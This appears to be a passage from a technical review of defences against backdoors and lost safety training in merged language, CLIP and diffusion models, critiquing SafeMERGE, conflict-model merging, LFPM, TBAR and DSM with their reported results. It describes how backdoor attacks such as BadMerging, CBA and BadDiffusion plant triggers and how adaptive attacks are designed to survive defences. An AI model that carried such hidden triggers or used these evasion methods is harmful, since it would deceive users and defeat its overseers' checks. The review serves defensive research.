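The criterion cannot detect when an update opposes safety training, although Djuhera and colleagues describe a low similarity as a sign that an update is unrelated or opposed to safety. An update of (−0.8, −0.6) also has a similarity of 0.8, even though it moves the layer against the original safety training. Reversing any update reverses its product with C too, so the angle between them stays the same. The formula therefore measures only whether fine-tuning changed the layer along the same directions as safety training, regardless of sign.

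SafeMERGE did well when Djuhera and colleagues tested it with four chat models on GSM8K and PubMedQA, a set of biomedical questions. The best thresholds were around 0.7, and the best merges gave the safe model a weight of 10% to 40%. SafeMERGE merged 28 of 64 layers in Llama 2, 29 of 64 in Llama 3.1 and 34 of 56 in the Qwen models. The table gives the share of unsafe answers on DirectHarm, a set of harmful prompts, followed by task accuracy. The "full merge" column is explained below.

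| Model and task | Original chat model | After fine-tuning | Full merge with the chat model | SafeMERGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, GSM8K | 5.0%, 22.7% | 27.8%, 27.4% | 9.5%, 25.9% | 7.5%, 27.0% |
| Llama 3.1, GSM8K | 11.3%, 73.8% | 28.3%, 78.2% | 13.5%, 77.1% | 8.8%, 78.5% |
| Qwen 2, GSM8K | 18.2%, 58.4% | 25.3%, 70.1% | 17.4%, 69.3% | 8.2%, 72.9% |
| Qwen 2.5, GSM8K | 14.2%, 54.6% | 22.1%, 77.0% | 17.7%, 65.7% | 10.1%, 78.4% |
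| Llama 2, PubMedQA | 5.0%, 55.2% | 12.5%, 72.6% | 8.1%, 64.5% | 8.1%, 72.2% |
| Llama 3.1, PubMedQA | 11.3%, 74.4% | 23.5%, 78.8% | 14.2%, 77.4% | 9.1%, 79.0% |
| Qwen 2, PubMedQA | 18.2%, 73.6% | 26.0%, 79.6% | 17.6%, 78.5% | 8.5%, 80.3% |
| Qwen 2.5, PubMedQA | 14.2%, 73.2% | 20.2%, 78.8% | 14.9%, 77.6% | 11.1%, 79.5% |

SafeMERGE never lowered accuracy by more than half a point compared with the fine-tuned model, and in six of the eight cases it produced fewer unsafe answers than the original chat model. Results were similar on three further tasks about telecommunications, where between 5.9% and 12.6% of answers were unsafe after SafeMERGE.

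The AI model Llama Guard judged whether answers were unsafe, and a second judge gave similar scores. Djuhera and colleagues chose the settings using the same prompts they used for the final results, though a check on separate data for Llama 3.1 gave almost the same threshold. They did not test jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's refusals) or backdoors. A backdoor that changes a film review's label would not obviously show up as a departure from safety training.

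### What does selecting layers add?

Farn, Su and colleagues (2025) use a simpler remedy in *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging*. They merge the model's weights from before and after fine-tuning, without testing individual layers. This is the same operation as averaging a suspect model with its base, or shrinking its task vector. They found that it restored much of the lost safety across several models and tasks while still improving task performance. It also needs no safety data, which they argue is important because developers rarely release the high-quality data used for the original safety training, and publicly available data is usually worse.

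The "full merge" column is Djuhera and colleagues' rerun of this idea. SafeMERGE was more accurate in all eight cases and produced fewer unsafe answers in seven, which they attribute to merging only some of the layers. But the comparison doesn't isolate that effect, because the full merge uses the original chat model, whereas SafeMERGE uses a model with extra safety training. For Qwen 2, the original gave unsafe answers to 18.2% of prompts and the extra-safe model to about 7%. Merging with the original could therefore hardly have matched SafeMERGE's 8.2%, whichever layers were merged. The formula printed for the rerun also adds half of the chat model's weights to the fine-tuned model's instead of averaging the two, so the rerun may not reproduce Farn and colleagues' method exactly.

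Llama 2 on PubMedQA is the most informative case. Both methods left 8.1% of answers unsafe, but SafeMERGE kept accuracy at 72.2%, compared with 64.5% for the full merge. Selecting which layers to merge probably explains part of that difference, since merging every layer also dilutes what the model has learned about the task.

Djuhera and colleagues varied the threshold τ while keeping the safe model the same, which separates the two effects better. Raising τ merged more layers, which made answers safer but reduced accuracy. Merging as few as eight layers removed a large part of the damage. Selection therefore helps preserve accuracy, but a developer could also preserve it by merging every layer and giving the safe model less weight. They did not compare these options at the same level of safety, or the chosen layers with an equal number picked at random.

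They compared the similarity test with one that selects layers by how far they have moved. On GSM8K with Llama 3.1, the distance test left 17.4% of answers unsafe and reduced accuracy to 42.1%, compared with 8.8% and 78.5% for the similarity test. As in the Fine-purifying experiments, the size of a layer's change was a poor guide on its own. However, 42.1% is also far below the original chat model's 73.8%. Both merged models came from that chat model, so a poor choice of layers seems unlikely to cause such a large drop by itself, and the distance test's settings may have been badly chosen.

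## Merging in a corrective model trained on clean data

GMS and SafeMERGE replace parts of a suspect model with parts of a trusted one. A defender who has clean data but no trusted model for the task can train one and merge it in. The simplest version uses an ordinary clean model fine-tuned on a tenth of the task's data. A more elaborate method, Linear Feature Path Minimization (LFPM), trains a model to counteract the backdoor after the merge and needs no data from the task.

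### Conflict models

Chen, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Neutralizing Backdoors through Information Conflicts for Large Language Models*, consider a defender who receives a language model from an untrusted supplier. The defender takes the original pre-trained model, fine-tunes it with LoRA on a small set of clean examples, and merges the result with the suspect model:

θ_merged = t · θ_conflict + (1 − t) · θ_suspect

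Chen and colleagues call the new model a conflict model because it is meant to contradict what the suspect model has learned about the trigger. But they train it without triggers or any information about a backdoor. The procedure is much like averaging the suspect model with a single clean model, which Arora and colleagues had tested, except that the defender trains the clean model.

The paper's introduction describes the clean set as less than 10% of the training samples, but the experiments used 10% by default. That is about 690 film reviews or 1,600 tweets, based on the dataset sizes in a follow-up paper, *Lethe* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2025). Fine-mixing mostly used 64 examples.

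The method also adds evidence to the prompt. The defender asks the suspect model for an answer and supporting facts, has GPT-3.5 rewrite those facts to contradict the answer, and adds the new text to the query. If the suspect model gives no useful facts, GPT-3.5 explains keywords from the query instead.

Chen and colleagues tested four models: GPT2-XL (1.5 billion parameters), GPT-J (6 billion), Llama and Llama 2 (7 billion each). They used five attacks on two classification tasks, SST-2 and a set of tweets labelled with six emotions:

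- BadEdit, ROME and MEMIT edit a few layers directly to link a trigger to a label.
- LWP poisons the early layers, which later fine-tuning changes least.
- CBA scatters several trigger words across the prompt and works only when all of them are present.

Three further attacks, DTBA, AutoPoison and VPI, targeted chat models. GPT-3.5 judged whether these models' answers were close enough to the expected ones. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR), then clean accuracy, with the 2024 results averaged over all models and attacks.

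| Task | No defence | Merging only | Prompt evidence only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 91.6%, 77.3% | 3.1%, 79.1% | 85.9%, 78.1% | 2.4%, 81.3% |
| Emotion | 84.3%, 81.3% | 3.9%, 84.1% | 76.8%, 83.2% | 3.5%, 85.8% |
| Chat | 43.1%, 86.8% | 4.5%, 88.2% | 39.0%, 86.7% | 3.4%, 89.3% |

Merging accounts for nearly all of the reduction in ASR. The prompt evidence lowered ASR by only four to eight points when used alone, and by about one point or less when added to the merge. Its main benefit was one or two points of accuracy. The exact figures need some caution because the paper's text and tables sometimes disagree. For example, the ASR for CBA on GPT2-XL and SST-2 after the defence is 15.3% in the text and 1.3% in the table.

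The abstract reports clean accuracy of over 90%, but the average on SST-2 was 81.3%. The editing attacks had greatly reduced the accuracy of some models, and merging recovered only part of the loss. GPT2-XL scored 57.9% after ROME, barely better than guessing between two labels, and 63.0% after the defence. Ordinary fine-tuning on clean data gave an average accuracy of 91.3% on SST-2 but left an average ASR of 29.1%. Most of that came from CBA, which still worked on 79% to 100% of inputs.

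### The choice of merging rule

Chen and colleagues compared four merging rules on Llama and included the prompt evidence each time. These averages cover 13 combinations of task and attack.

| Rule | How it combines the two models | Average ASR | Highest ASR | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Weighted average of the parameters | 2.2% | 10.5% | 84.1% |
| SLERP | Moves along an arc from one model to the other | 3.2% | 17.0% | 83.2% |
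| TIES | Keeps the largest changes and resolves conflicting signs | 6.0% | 36.5% | 80.7% |
| Passthrough | Takes whole layers from one model or the other | 2.7% | 8.6% | 85.7% |

They say that all four rules reduced ASR to below 5%, but their own table shows exceptions for each. TIES did worst. It left an ASR of 36.5% for the DTBA chat attack and 22.5% for BadEdit on the emotion task, where it also reduced accuracy from 91.7% to 52.6%. Keeping the largest changes may preserve a concentrated backdoor, as it did in the "Sel" version of Fine-mixing. However, TIES reduced the ASR of ROME, another concentrated edit, to zero on the same task.

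The difference in results between the linear rule and SLERP is probably not meaningful. SLERP multiplies the suspect model by sin((1 − t)φ)/sin φ and the conflict model by sin(tφ)/sin φ, where φ is the angle between their parameter vectors. Two models fine-tuned from the same base normally point in almost the same direction. If φ is 0.1 radians and t is 0.5, both multipliers are 0.5006, compared with 0.5 for the linear rule. Yet on the emotion task, CBA had an ASR of 8.0% with the linear rule and 0.8% with SLERP. This gap more likely reflects chance or different settings than the merging rule itself.

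### Is the suspect model still worth keeping?

Chen and colleagues report how a conflict model performed on its own in one emotion-classification test. It was 93% accurate and had an ASR of 6%, compared with 92% and 8% after merging with the suspect model. A defender in that position should use the conflict model alone. Merging makes more sense when a small clean sample is not enough to teach a model the whole task. That may be true of general conversation, which this comparison did not test.

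Merging with a clean model does not always remove a backdoor. In another experiment, Chen and colleagues merged a model fine-tuned on all the clean emotion data with one fine-tuned on backdoor data, and the trigger still worked on 83% of inputs. They think this shows that merged models normally inherit the abilities of both original models, and that their own method is different because it eliminates a hidden ability. A simpler explanation is that training only on backdoor data produced a stronger backdoor, which survived being scaled down.

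They also tried an adaptive attack on the emotion task, in which the attacker trains a conflict model and subtracts it from the backdoored model in advance. After the defence, ASR was between 8.6% and 15.3%, compared with 3.6% to 11.3% for the ordinary CBA attack. This is a mild test, because none of their attacks trained the backdoor to survive merging the way BadMerging does.

The follow-up, *Lethe*, uses the same approach, with SLERP as the default and dictionary definitions from WordNet in place of GPT-3.5's text. On a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model, Chen and colleagues report that the average ASR across the five classification attacks fell from 91.8% to 2.9%, while accuracy rose from 79.7% to 83.6%.

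### Why averaging weights roughly averages features

LFPM, which Zhu and colleagues presented at the ICML conference in 2026, is designed for merges of several tasks, like those in the DAM experiments. The defender trains an "anti-backdoor" model and combines its task vector with that of the suspect merge:

θ_purified = θ_base + (1 − α)τ_suspect + ατ_anti

The method relies on an observation about features, the numbers that a network's layers compute from an input. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Emergence of Cross-Task Linearity in Pretraining-Finetuning Paradigm*, studied pairs of models fine-tuned from the same pre-trained model on different tasks. When they mixed the two models' weights, the features at each layer were often close to the same mixture of the two models' features:

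f((1 − α)θ₁ + αθ₂) ≈ (1 − α)f(θ₁) + αf(θ₂)

They named this cross-task linearity. It would be exact if the features changed at a constant rate all the way from one set of weights to the other. Networks are not linear, but models fine-tuned from the same starting point are usually close together, and a curve is nearly straight over a short distance. Zhu and colleagues derive a limit on the error:

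error ≤ α(1 − α) · λ · d² / 2

Here d is the distance between the two sets of weights and λ is the greatest curvature along the path between them. For example, if a network has one weight, w, and its only feature is w², then λ is 2. If the two models have weights of 1.0 and 1.2, the halfway model has a feature of 1.1² = 1.21 and the average of the two features is 1.22, so the error is 0.01. If the weights are 1 and 3, the halfway model has a feature of 4 and the average is 5, so the error is 1. Ten times the distance gives a hundred times the error. For a given pair of models, the limit on the error is highest at the halfway point.

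Cross-task linearity lets the defender predict how a merged model will process an image. The defender can run the suspect and anti-backdoor models separately, mix their features and train on the result, without rebuilding the merged weights at every step.

### How LFPM trains the anti-backdoor model

LFPM requires the defender to trust the pre-trained CLIP model, which stands in for a clean reference model, and 10,000 labelled photographs from ImageNet, a large general-purpose collection. Unlike DAM, it needs no images from the merged models' tasks.

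1. **Split the features.** CLIP describes each image with a vector z of 512 numbers. The defender learns 16 directions in this space, which form the columns of a matrix U. The projection P_s = UUᵀ keeps only the part of z in those directions, called the adversarial subspace, and P_t = I − P_s keeps the rest, called the clean subspace. The defender chooses U to minimise L(h(P_t z), y) − L(h(P_s z), y) + ‖UᵀU − I‖, where h is the classifier and y the correct label. This makes the clean part good for classifying ImageNet photographs and the adversarial part bad for it. The last term keeps the 16 directions at right angles to one another.
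2. **Learn a visual prompt.** This is a set of ten learned vectors that the model receives with each image, and it takes the place of a trigger. The defender trains it to leave the clean part of the pre-trained model's features unchanged while moving the adversarial part of the suspect model's features as far as possible. It should also move every image's features to nearly the same place, because triggered images tend to cluster.
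3. **Make a first anti-backdoor model.** The defender fine-tunes a copy of the pre-trained model to classify the photographs correctly with and without the prompt, then merges the copy with the suspect model.
4. **Train it along the path.** For each batch, the defender shifts the prompt slightly in the direction that most increases the loss. The defender then trains the anti-backdoor model to classify clean photographs correctly, and to give correct labels when its features for prompted photographs are mixed with the suspect model's. The mixtures give the anti-backdoor model a weight of 0.9 to 1.0. Each update also includes a tenth of the gradient from the suspect model, to approximate the gradient at points between the two.
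5. **Merge.** Zhu and colleagues used α = 0.5 against BadMerging and α = 0.8 against LoBAM.

The pseudocode for step 1 reverses the signs of the two losses, which would swap the two subspaces. The equation in the main text fits the description, so the reversal is probably a misprint.

The 16 directions that step 1 labels "adversarial" are those least useful for recognising ImageNet photographs. The label is too strong, because the formula does not link these directions to a backdoor. Zhu and colleagues justify the split by proving that a change to the features leaves the classifier's output the same only if it is at right angles to the directions the classifier uses. But a working trigger changes the suspect model's output, so its effect cannot lie entirely outside those directions.

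Their ablation gives a better idea of what each part contributes:

| Version | ASR on the target task | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 1.1% | 58.7% |
| Without the feature split | 3.9% | 55.2% |
| Without shifting the prompt in step 4 | 1.4% | 57.3% |
| Without the path loss and added gradient in step 4 | 39.9% | 61.6% |

The training along the path does most of the work against the backdoor. The split mainly preserves accuracy.

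### Results against BadMerging and LoBAM

In the main experiments, Zhu and colleagues merged six CLIP models. The attacker supplied the model for everyday objects (CIFAR-100), and the trigger was meant to make the merged model misidentify makes and models of car. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) on cars, then the average clean accuracy over the six tasks.

| Defence | BadMerging | LoBAM |
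|---|---|---|
| None | 98.42%, 63.62% | 86.12%, 58.36% |
| IBVS | 64.18%, 42.85% | 8.56%, 38.77% |
| SAU | 63.00%, 47.00% | 7.30%, 49.23% |
| SAM | 10.03%, 40.55% | 3.18%, 53.66% |
| PAM | 4.42%, 46.72% | 3.07%, 52.19% |
| LFPM | 0.49%, 58.67% | 3.84%, 54.45% |

SAM, or sharpness-aware minimisation, trains a model to keep its loss low even after the most damaging small change to its weights. PAM is a variant that computes its updates at points between the model's initial and current weights. Against LoBAM, both performed about as well as LFPM, with slightly lower ASRs and one or two points less accuracy. But Zhu and colleagues trained both on the prompts from LFPM's step 2, so these results are partly a test of LFPM. They suggest that good prompts and a standard training method are enough against LoBAM, the weaker attack. Against BadMerging, LFPM's main advantage over PAM was that its accuracy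 was 12 points higher.

The loss of about five points of accuracy under BadMerging was uneven across tasks. Accuracy fell from 62.2% to 45.7% on satellite images and from 43.1% to 33.3% on traffic signs, but by no more than three points on any other task. This is probably because satellite images and traffic signs look much less like ImageNet photographs than pets or everyday objects do. A defender whose tasks use images unlike those in ImageNet can expect a larger loss of accuracy.

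On the five other tasks, LFPM cut the share of predictions that the trigger changed from 69.6% to 11.7%. (Zhu and colleagues give the second figure as 9.85%, but that average includes the car task.)

Besides removing the planted backdoor, LFPM seems to make the merged model resistant to a pattern that works without any poisoning. When Zhu and colleagues tested the clean car model from this merge alone, the BadMerging trigger fooled it on 79.3% of images, but the merged model's ASR with LFPM was 0.49%. The resistance fits how LFPM trains, because its prompts imitate a general disturbance rather than one particular trigger.

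The results held up in several other settings. With a larger CLIP model, LFPM reduced the ASR of BadMerging from 85.0% to 0.9%, and accuracy fell from 65.0% to 61.9%. With three other merging methods, ASR was about 1%. In a merge with two separate attackers, ASR was 0.7% for one target task and 9.8% for the other. The 9.8% is no cause for concern, because a clean model for that task had an ASR of 10.6%.

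The theory fits these results less well. Zhu and colleagues measured cross-task linearity after training and found that it held only when the anti-backdoor model's weight was between about 0.6 and 1.0. Their best result, 0.49%, comes from a merge at 0.5, which is outside that range and is where the limit on the error is highest. The path loss in step 4 does not cover 0.5 either, since it includes only weights from 0.9 upwards. Cross-task linearity therefore does not explain why LFPM works at 0.5.

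The defender also has to choose α without being able to measure ASR, but this matters less for LFPM than for competing methods. When Zhu and colleagues varied α from 0 to 1, LFPM had the lowest ASR overall for both attacks.

### An attacker who knows about LFPM

Zhu and colleagues strengthened BadMerging in two ways to counter LFPM. To defeat the feature split, the attacker makes the features of triggered images resemble those of clean images from the target class. To defeat the training along the path, the attacker mixes the features of triggered and clean images at random and trains the model to give the target label for every mixture.

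Without a defence, this attack worked on 99.96% of triggered images. LFPM reduced that to 2.38%, while average accuracy fell from 62.7% to 57.1%. The attack still worked on 18.1% of triggered images with PAM and 32.3% with SAM.

This is a more relevant test than most defences in this field receive, but it has two weaknesses. First, the printed formula adds the cosine similarity between triggered and clean features to a loss that the attacker minimises. Taken literally, that would push the features apart, the opposite of what the text describes. It may be a misprint, or "cos" may stand for a distance. Second, the attacker never runs the defence. A more determined attacker could train their own prompts and anti-backdoor model, then adjust the backdoor until it survived the merge. ImageNet and the pre-trained CLIP model are both public, so the main obstacle would be computing time, and LFPM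 took about 19 minutes per run.

### Can editing weights separate the backdoor from useful knowledge?

Zhu and colleagues designed LFPM around features because they think backdoor and useful changes are too entangled to separate by editing the weights directly. Their main evidence is the poor performance of IBVS, a defence that plants a backdoor with a simple trigger, a white square, in a separate model and subtracts the resulting weight change from the suspect merge. Against BadMerging, IBVS lowered accuracy by about 21 points and still left an ASR of 64.2%. This result could equally mean that the weight change produced by a white square is a poor estimate of the one produced by BadMerging's trigger.

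Abdelraheem, Favero and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion about CLIP. They build on weight disentanglement, an idea from *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space* (2023). Task vectors are disentangled if each one affects the model only on inputs from its own task. Abdelraheem and colleagues treat clean and triggered images as two tasks. Their method, TBAR, fine-tunes the suspect model a little further on triggered images with the attacker's label, which isolates the change responsible for the backdoor:

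τ_trigger = θ_after − θ_suspect

θ_clean = θ_suspect − ατ_trigger

On three image datasets and three types of trigger, this reduced ASR from more than 91% to 2% or less and kept at least 95% of the model's accuracy. A trigger vector computed from an ImageNet model also removed the same trigger from models trained on other datasets. Abdelraheem and colleagues report that TBAR completely removed BadMerging from merged models and preserved almost all of their accuracy.

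Direct edits to the weights, such as TBAR, can separate a useful change from a backdoor change if the defender has examples of the trigger, so the claim that they cannot is too strong. In the three-parameter example, C carried a useful change of 0.4 and a backdoor change of 0.8, and no mask could shrink one without the other. A defender who had estimated the 0.8 from triggered inputs could subtract it, reducing C from 2.2 to 1.4 and leaving the useful change intact.

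Most defenders do not have the trigger, so Abdelraheem and colleagues tried to reconstruct it from clean images with DECREE, an existing detector. On a small CLIP model, this brought ASR below 1% for three attacks, but accuracy fell by up to six points. On a larger model, a patch trigger still worked on 15.3% of images. The approach could not be used against BadCLIP, an attack with an optimised patch, because DECREE does not detect it.

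LFPM does not have to reconstruct the trigger. This is a better argument for it than the contrast between features and weights, because its last step is a weighted average of two models' parameters. The defender uses features earlier, when deciding what the second model should learn.

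## Shrinking suspicious blocks towards a trusted reference

Most of the defences so far protect classifiers, and many use labels or class probabilities to decide what to change. An image generator may have neither. *DiffSafeMerge*, published by Jiayang Zhang, Ji Guo and colleagues in August 2026, presents a defence (DSM) for merging diffusion models, a common kind of image generator. DSM perturbs the inputs of a merged model, looks for parts of each source model that respond strongly, and shrinks those parts towards a reference model that the defender trusts.

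Users of AI image sites such as Civitai routinely merge small LoRA add-ons and upload the results for others to merge again. In *Customization under Fire*, Chen, He and colleagues (2026) hid harmful behaviour in such add-ons and found that it still worked almost every time after more than five rounds of merging. DSM deals with the simpler case of whole models that make images without a text prompt.

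### How a diffusion model removes noise

During training, the developer mixes each image with random noise:

x_t = √ᾱ_t · x₀ + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε

Here x₀ is the image, ε is the noise, and ᾱ_t falls from almost 1 to almost 0 as the step number t rises. The model receives x_t and t and predicts ε. Its denoising loss is the mean squared difference between the predicted and actual noise. To make a new image, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little of the predicted noise at each step, over 1,000 steps in the DSM experiments. Textbooks such as *Generative Models* (2026) call adding noise the forward process and removing it the reverse process.

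Without a text prompt, a trigger can only go in the starting noise. Chou, Chen and Ho (2022), in *How to Backdoor Diffusion Models?*, added a grey box to the noise and trained a model to turn the marked noise into a fixed picture, such as a hat. With a fifth of the training data poisoned, this attack, BadDiffusion, needed only ten epochs of fine-tuning on a public model. Ordinary images did not get worse. The model's Fréchet inception distance (FID), a standard measure of image quality where lower is better, fell from 14.83 before the attack to 8.89 after the full 50 epochs.

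DAM cannot protect a diffusion model without changes, because Yang and colleagues train its mask on the entropy of class probabilities, and a diffusion model outputs an estimate of noise. Adapting it would require new rules for where to place the perturbation and how to treat the different diffusion steps. The DSM researchers chose not to compare their method with an untested redesign.

Most existing defences for diffusion models start from a single suspected model. In *Backdoor Sentinel* (2026), for example, an auditor looks for steps at which the noise predictions are abnormal, and the provider then fine-tunes the model at those steps. Someone merging several models may not know which one to suspect.

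### What the defender has

DSM is intended for a service that automatically merges models from public repositories. The defender can read all the models' weights and has a trusted reference model from which they were all fine-tuned. The defender also has a few clean, unlabelled images: eight from CIFAR-10 or four from CelebA-HQ, a set of celebrity faces.

In the threat model, the attacker may control one or more source models and may know the reference, the merging coefficients and the defence. The defender has a copy of the reference, a set of clean images and a merging process that the attacker cannot alter.

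Under the threat model, the service also cannot reject a model on suspicion, inspect each model by hand or retrain it. Someone who merges two models at home has no such restrictions and could leave out the one they trust less.

### Scoring each block

The defender divides the network into blocks and scores each source model's contribution to each block:

1. **Remove one contribution.** Merge the models, then make a copy that lacks one model's change to one block. With two models, do this at ratios of 25:75, 50:50 and 75:25.
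2. **Compare the responses.** Give both versions the same noisy images and record the difference d between their predictions. Then alter the noise by a tenth of its size and record how much the difference changes, e. The alterations are extra noise, a patch, an overlaid mask and a texture.
3. **Measure amplification.** Calculate log(1 + MSE(e)/MSE(d)), where MSE is the mean squared value. Taking the lower quartile over all the tests prevents one extreme response from deciding the score.
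4. **Measure consistency.** Check whether e points in the same direction at different merge ratios, and multiply the amplification by the cosine similarity. A negative similarity counts as zero.
5. **Allow for usefulness.** Measure how much the denoising loss on clean images rises when the contribution is missing. Lower the risk score of contributions that the model needs.

Suppose that removing a contribution changes the predictions on clean images by a mean square of 0.01. If stress adds 0.03 to this, the amplification is log 4, or about 1.39. If stress adds 0.001, the amplification is only about 0.10. In the first case, the contribution matters much more under stress than on ordinary images, which is how the researchers expect a backdoor to behave.

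DSM uses four alterations fixed in advance, whereas ANP and AWM search for the most damaging perturbation. DSM therefore depends on at least one of those alterations acting somewhat like the real trigger.

The adjustment for usefulness brings back the problem from the three-parameter example. If a backdoor sits in a block that also matters for ordinary images, the adjustment lowers that block's risk score, which helps protect the backdoor.

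The score could also miss harmful behaviour that needs no trigger. *LoRango* (2026) describes pairs of image add-ons that seem harmless separately but produce the attacker's chosen change in about 98% of images when a user loads both. That behaviour would also appear on clean inputs. DSM subtracts the clean response before measuring amplification, so it would have little left to detect.

### Shrinking without passing the weight on

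The defender rescales the block scores so that the lower half become 0 and roughly the top tenth become 1. Each source model then gets a minimum score that applies to all its blocks. For the model with the riskiest block, the minimum is 0.7. Any other model gets a proportionate minimum if its own riskiest block scores at least 45% as high, and none otherwise. The new coefficient for model i in block g is:

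c = α(1 − ηa)

α is the original merging coefficient, a is the risk score and η is the overall strength of the defence. At full strength, with two equally weighted models, the riskier one loses at least 70% of its contribution to every block. This happens even if both models are clean, unless their scores are practically zero. DSM is therefore less selective than its block-by-block scoring suggests.

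The removed weight goes to the reference model. Many merging methods instead rescale the remaining coefficients to add up to 1 again. To see why that is dangerous, suppose two models each have a coefficient of 0.5 and each contain a different backdoor. Each backdoor is a change of 0.8 to one parameter and works if more than 0.3 of the change is left. The defender gives model A a risk score of 0.8 and model B a score of 0.6.

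| | Ordinary merge | DSM | Coefficients rescaled to add up to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A: coefficient, backdoor left | 0.5, 0.40 | 0.1, 0.08 | 0.33, 0.27 |
| Model B: coefficient, backdoor left | 0.5, 0.40 | 0.2, 0.16 | 0.67, 0.53 |
| Weight returned to the reference | 0 | 0.7 | 0 |

DSM disables both backdoors, whereas rescaling makes B's backdoor stronger than in the ordinary merge, because B receives most of the weight that A lost. If both models had the same risk score, rescaling would restore the original coefficients and undo the defence. DSM's rule also removes 70% of the useful changes in this block. A separate limit keeps at least 15% of the sources' combined weight in each block.

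Finally, the defender builds five versions, with η at 1, 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 and 0, and measures each version's denoising loss on the clean images. DSM returns the strongest version whose loss is no more than 2% above that of the ordinary merge. The process averaged 16 minutes on a GPU, though the time varied widely.

### Ten easy cases and four harder ones

The experiments used four attacks:

- BadDiffusion.
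- VillanDiffusion, a broader framework from Chou, Chen and Ho (2023), in *VillanDiffusion*, that covers several kinds of diffusion model and several ways of sampling from them.
- UIBDiffusion, whose trigger is a pattern too faint for people to notice, as *UIBDiffusion* (2024) describes.
- BadMerging, which Zhang and colleagues had designed to survive different merging coefficients.

For each attack and dataset, the researchers merged a clean model with a backdoored one, then merged two backdoored models. One backdoor produced a hat and the other a cat. They had no UIBDiffusion models for CelebA-HQ, which left 14 combinations of source models and 21 target images to test. All merges used equal coefficients. They counted an attack as successful if the mean squared error (MSE) between the generated image and the attacker's target was below 0.05.

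Ordinary averaging had already reduced the attack success rate (ASR) to zero in 10 of the 14 cases, so only the other four test whether DSM removes a working backdoor. The table gives those four and the remaining CelebA-HQ cases, with ASR followed by FID on images made without a trigger. Where there were two targets, ASR is for the more successful one.

| Dataset, attack, backdoored models | Ordinary merge | ANP | Clean fine-tuning | DSM |
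|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, BadMerging, one | 100%, 429 | 0%, 248 | 0.2%, 54 | 0%, 50 |
| CIFAR-10, BadMerging, two | 100%, 434 | 0%, 244 | 92.2%, 54 | 0%, 60 |
| CIFAR-10, VillanDiffusion, two | 0.2%, 49 | 0%, 256 | 0%, 62 | 0%, 47 |
| CelebA-HQ, BadMerging, two | 48.0%, 141 | 0%, 453 | 14.1%, 81 | 0%, 142 |
| CelebA-HQ, BadMerging, one | 0%, 166 | 0%, 513 | 0%, 76 | 0%, 188 |
| CelebA-HQ, BadDiffusion, one | 0%, 93 | 0%, 419 | 0%, 83 | 0%, 64 |
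| CelebA-HQ, BadDiffusion, two | 0%, 82 | 0%, 453 | 0%, 141 | 0%, 78 |
| CelebA-HQ, VillanDiffusion, one | 0%, 248 | 0%, 285 | 0%, 82 | 0%, 340 |
| CelebA-HQ, VillanDiffusion, two | 0%, 186 | 0%, 386 | 0%, 102 | 0%, 187 |

DSM brought ASR to zero in all four harder cases, but only one of them is a good test. The researchers used the two CIFAR-10 BadMerging cases to tune the method. Those merges were also badly broken before the defence, with an FID of about 430 on ordinary images, compared with 50 for a merge of two clean models, so anyone who looked at a few samples would have noticed. In the VillanDiffusion case, ASR was only 0.2% before the defence, which means that two images out of 1,024 matched the target. The remaining case, a merge of two BadMerging models on CelebA-HQ, was not used for tuning. DSM lowered its ASR from 48.0% to zero and hardly changed its FID.

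The researchers repeated the DSM tests with three random seeds and found no successful attacks in 3,072 triggered images for each CIFAR-10 target, or in 768 for each CelebA-HQ target. The upper ends of the 95% confidence intervals for the attack success rate are 0.125% and 0.498%, respectively. These intervals account for random variation in the starting noise for the models tested, but don't apply to other attacks or source models.

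MSE, a more detailed measure, supports the CIFAR-10 results. After DSM, triggered images had an average MSE of 0.2406 from the hat in every case. Chou and colleagues measured 0.241 for a clean model with the same target, so the repaired models seem to respond to the trigger much as a clean model does. DSM also helped in some cases where ASR was already zero. For example, the ordinary merge of two BadDiffusion models had an MSE of 0.2049, which suggests that the trigger still made some images more like the hat.

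By the same measure, DSM weakened the backdoors without removing them in one CelebA-HQ case, where both models had VillanDiffusion backdoors. ASR was zero, but triggered images after DSM still had a structural similarity of 0.13 to the hat and 0.11 to the cat, on a scale where 1 means identical. The ordinary merge had scored 0.20 and 0.16. In all the other CelebA-HQ cases, the similarity after DSM was below 0.001.

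A zero ASR also does not show that the backdoor has been permanently removed. In *Suppression Is Not Erasure*, Fu and Gao (2026) repaired backdoored language-model add-ons with several weight-editing methods, including ANP, then fine-tuned the repaired add-ons on just five examples. For most methods, ASR rose to between 91.7% and 100% after a single epoch. The DSM experiments include no such test.

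### Image quality

FID compares the features that an image-recognition network computes for generated and real images. With few images, the usual estimate is biased upwards. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Sample-Optimal Estimation of the Fréchet Inception Distance* that removing this bias can require a great many images. According to *Effectively Unbiased FID and Inception Score and where to find them* (2019), the bias also depends on the model, so using the same number of images for every model does not make their scores fully comparable. The DSM researchers used only 1,024 images per seed for CIFAR-10 and 256 for CelebA-HQ, and they warn against comparing their scores with those from other papers. With so few images, a difference of a few points means little, though one of a hundred is hard to dismiss.

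On CIFAR-10, DSM's FID ranged from 46.38 to 57.11 and averaged 49.67 over the three seeds. In the five CIFAR-10 cases missing from the table, where averaging had already stopped the attack, DSM scored 0.1 to 3.4 points worse than the ordinary merge.

CelebA-HQ was much worse, with an average of 164.07. With one VillanDiffusion model, DSM raised the FID from 248 to 340, even though no attacks succeeded against the ordinary merge. The quality check accepted this version because its denoising loss stayed within the 2% limit. Evidently, denoising loss on four images is a poor guide to the quality of the finished pictures, which depend on a thousand consecutive steps.

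The paper mainly compares DSM with ANP, the only other method with zero ASR in every case. With one seed, DSM's average FID was 50.2 on CIFAR-10 and 166.2 on CelebA-HQ, compared with 243.4 and 418.0 for ANP. DSM is clearly better, but ANP is a weak baseline. In 2022, Chou and colleagues used ANP on diffusion models to recover the attacker's target image and found it unstable, since doubling a small learning rate was enough to make it fail.

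Fine-tuning the merged model on clean images is a more serious alternative. It is less safe than DSM, since it left a backdoor in three cases, including one with an ASR of 92.2%. But on CelebA-HQ, a trigger still worked in only one of the six fine-tuned cases, and the average FID was about 94, much better than DSM's 166.

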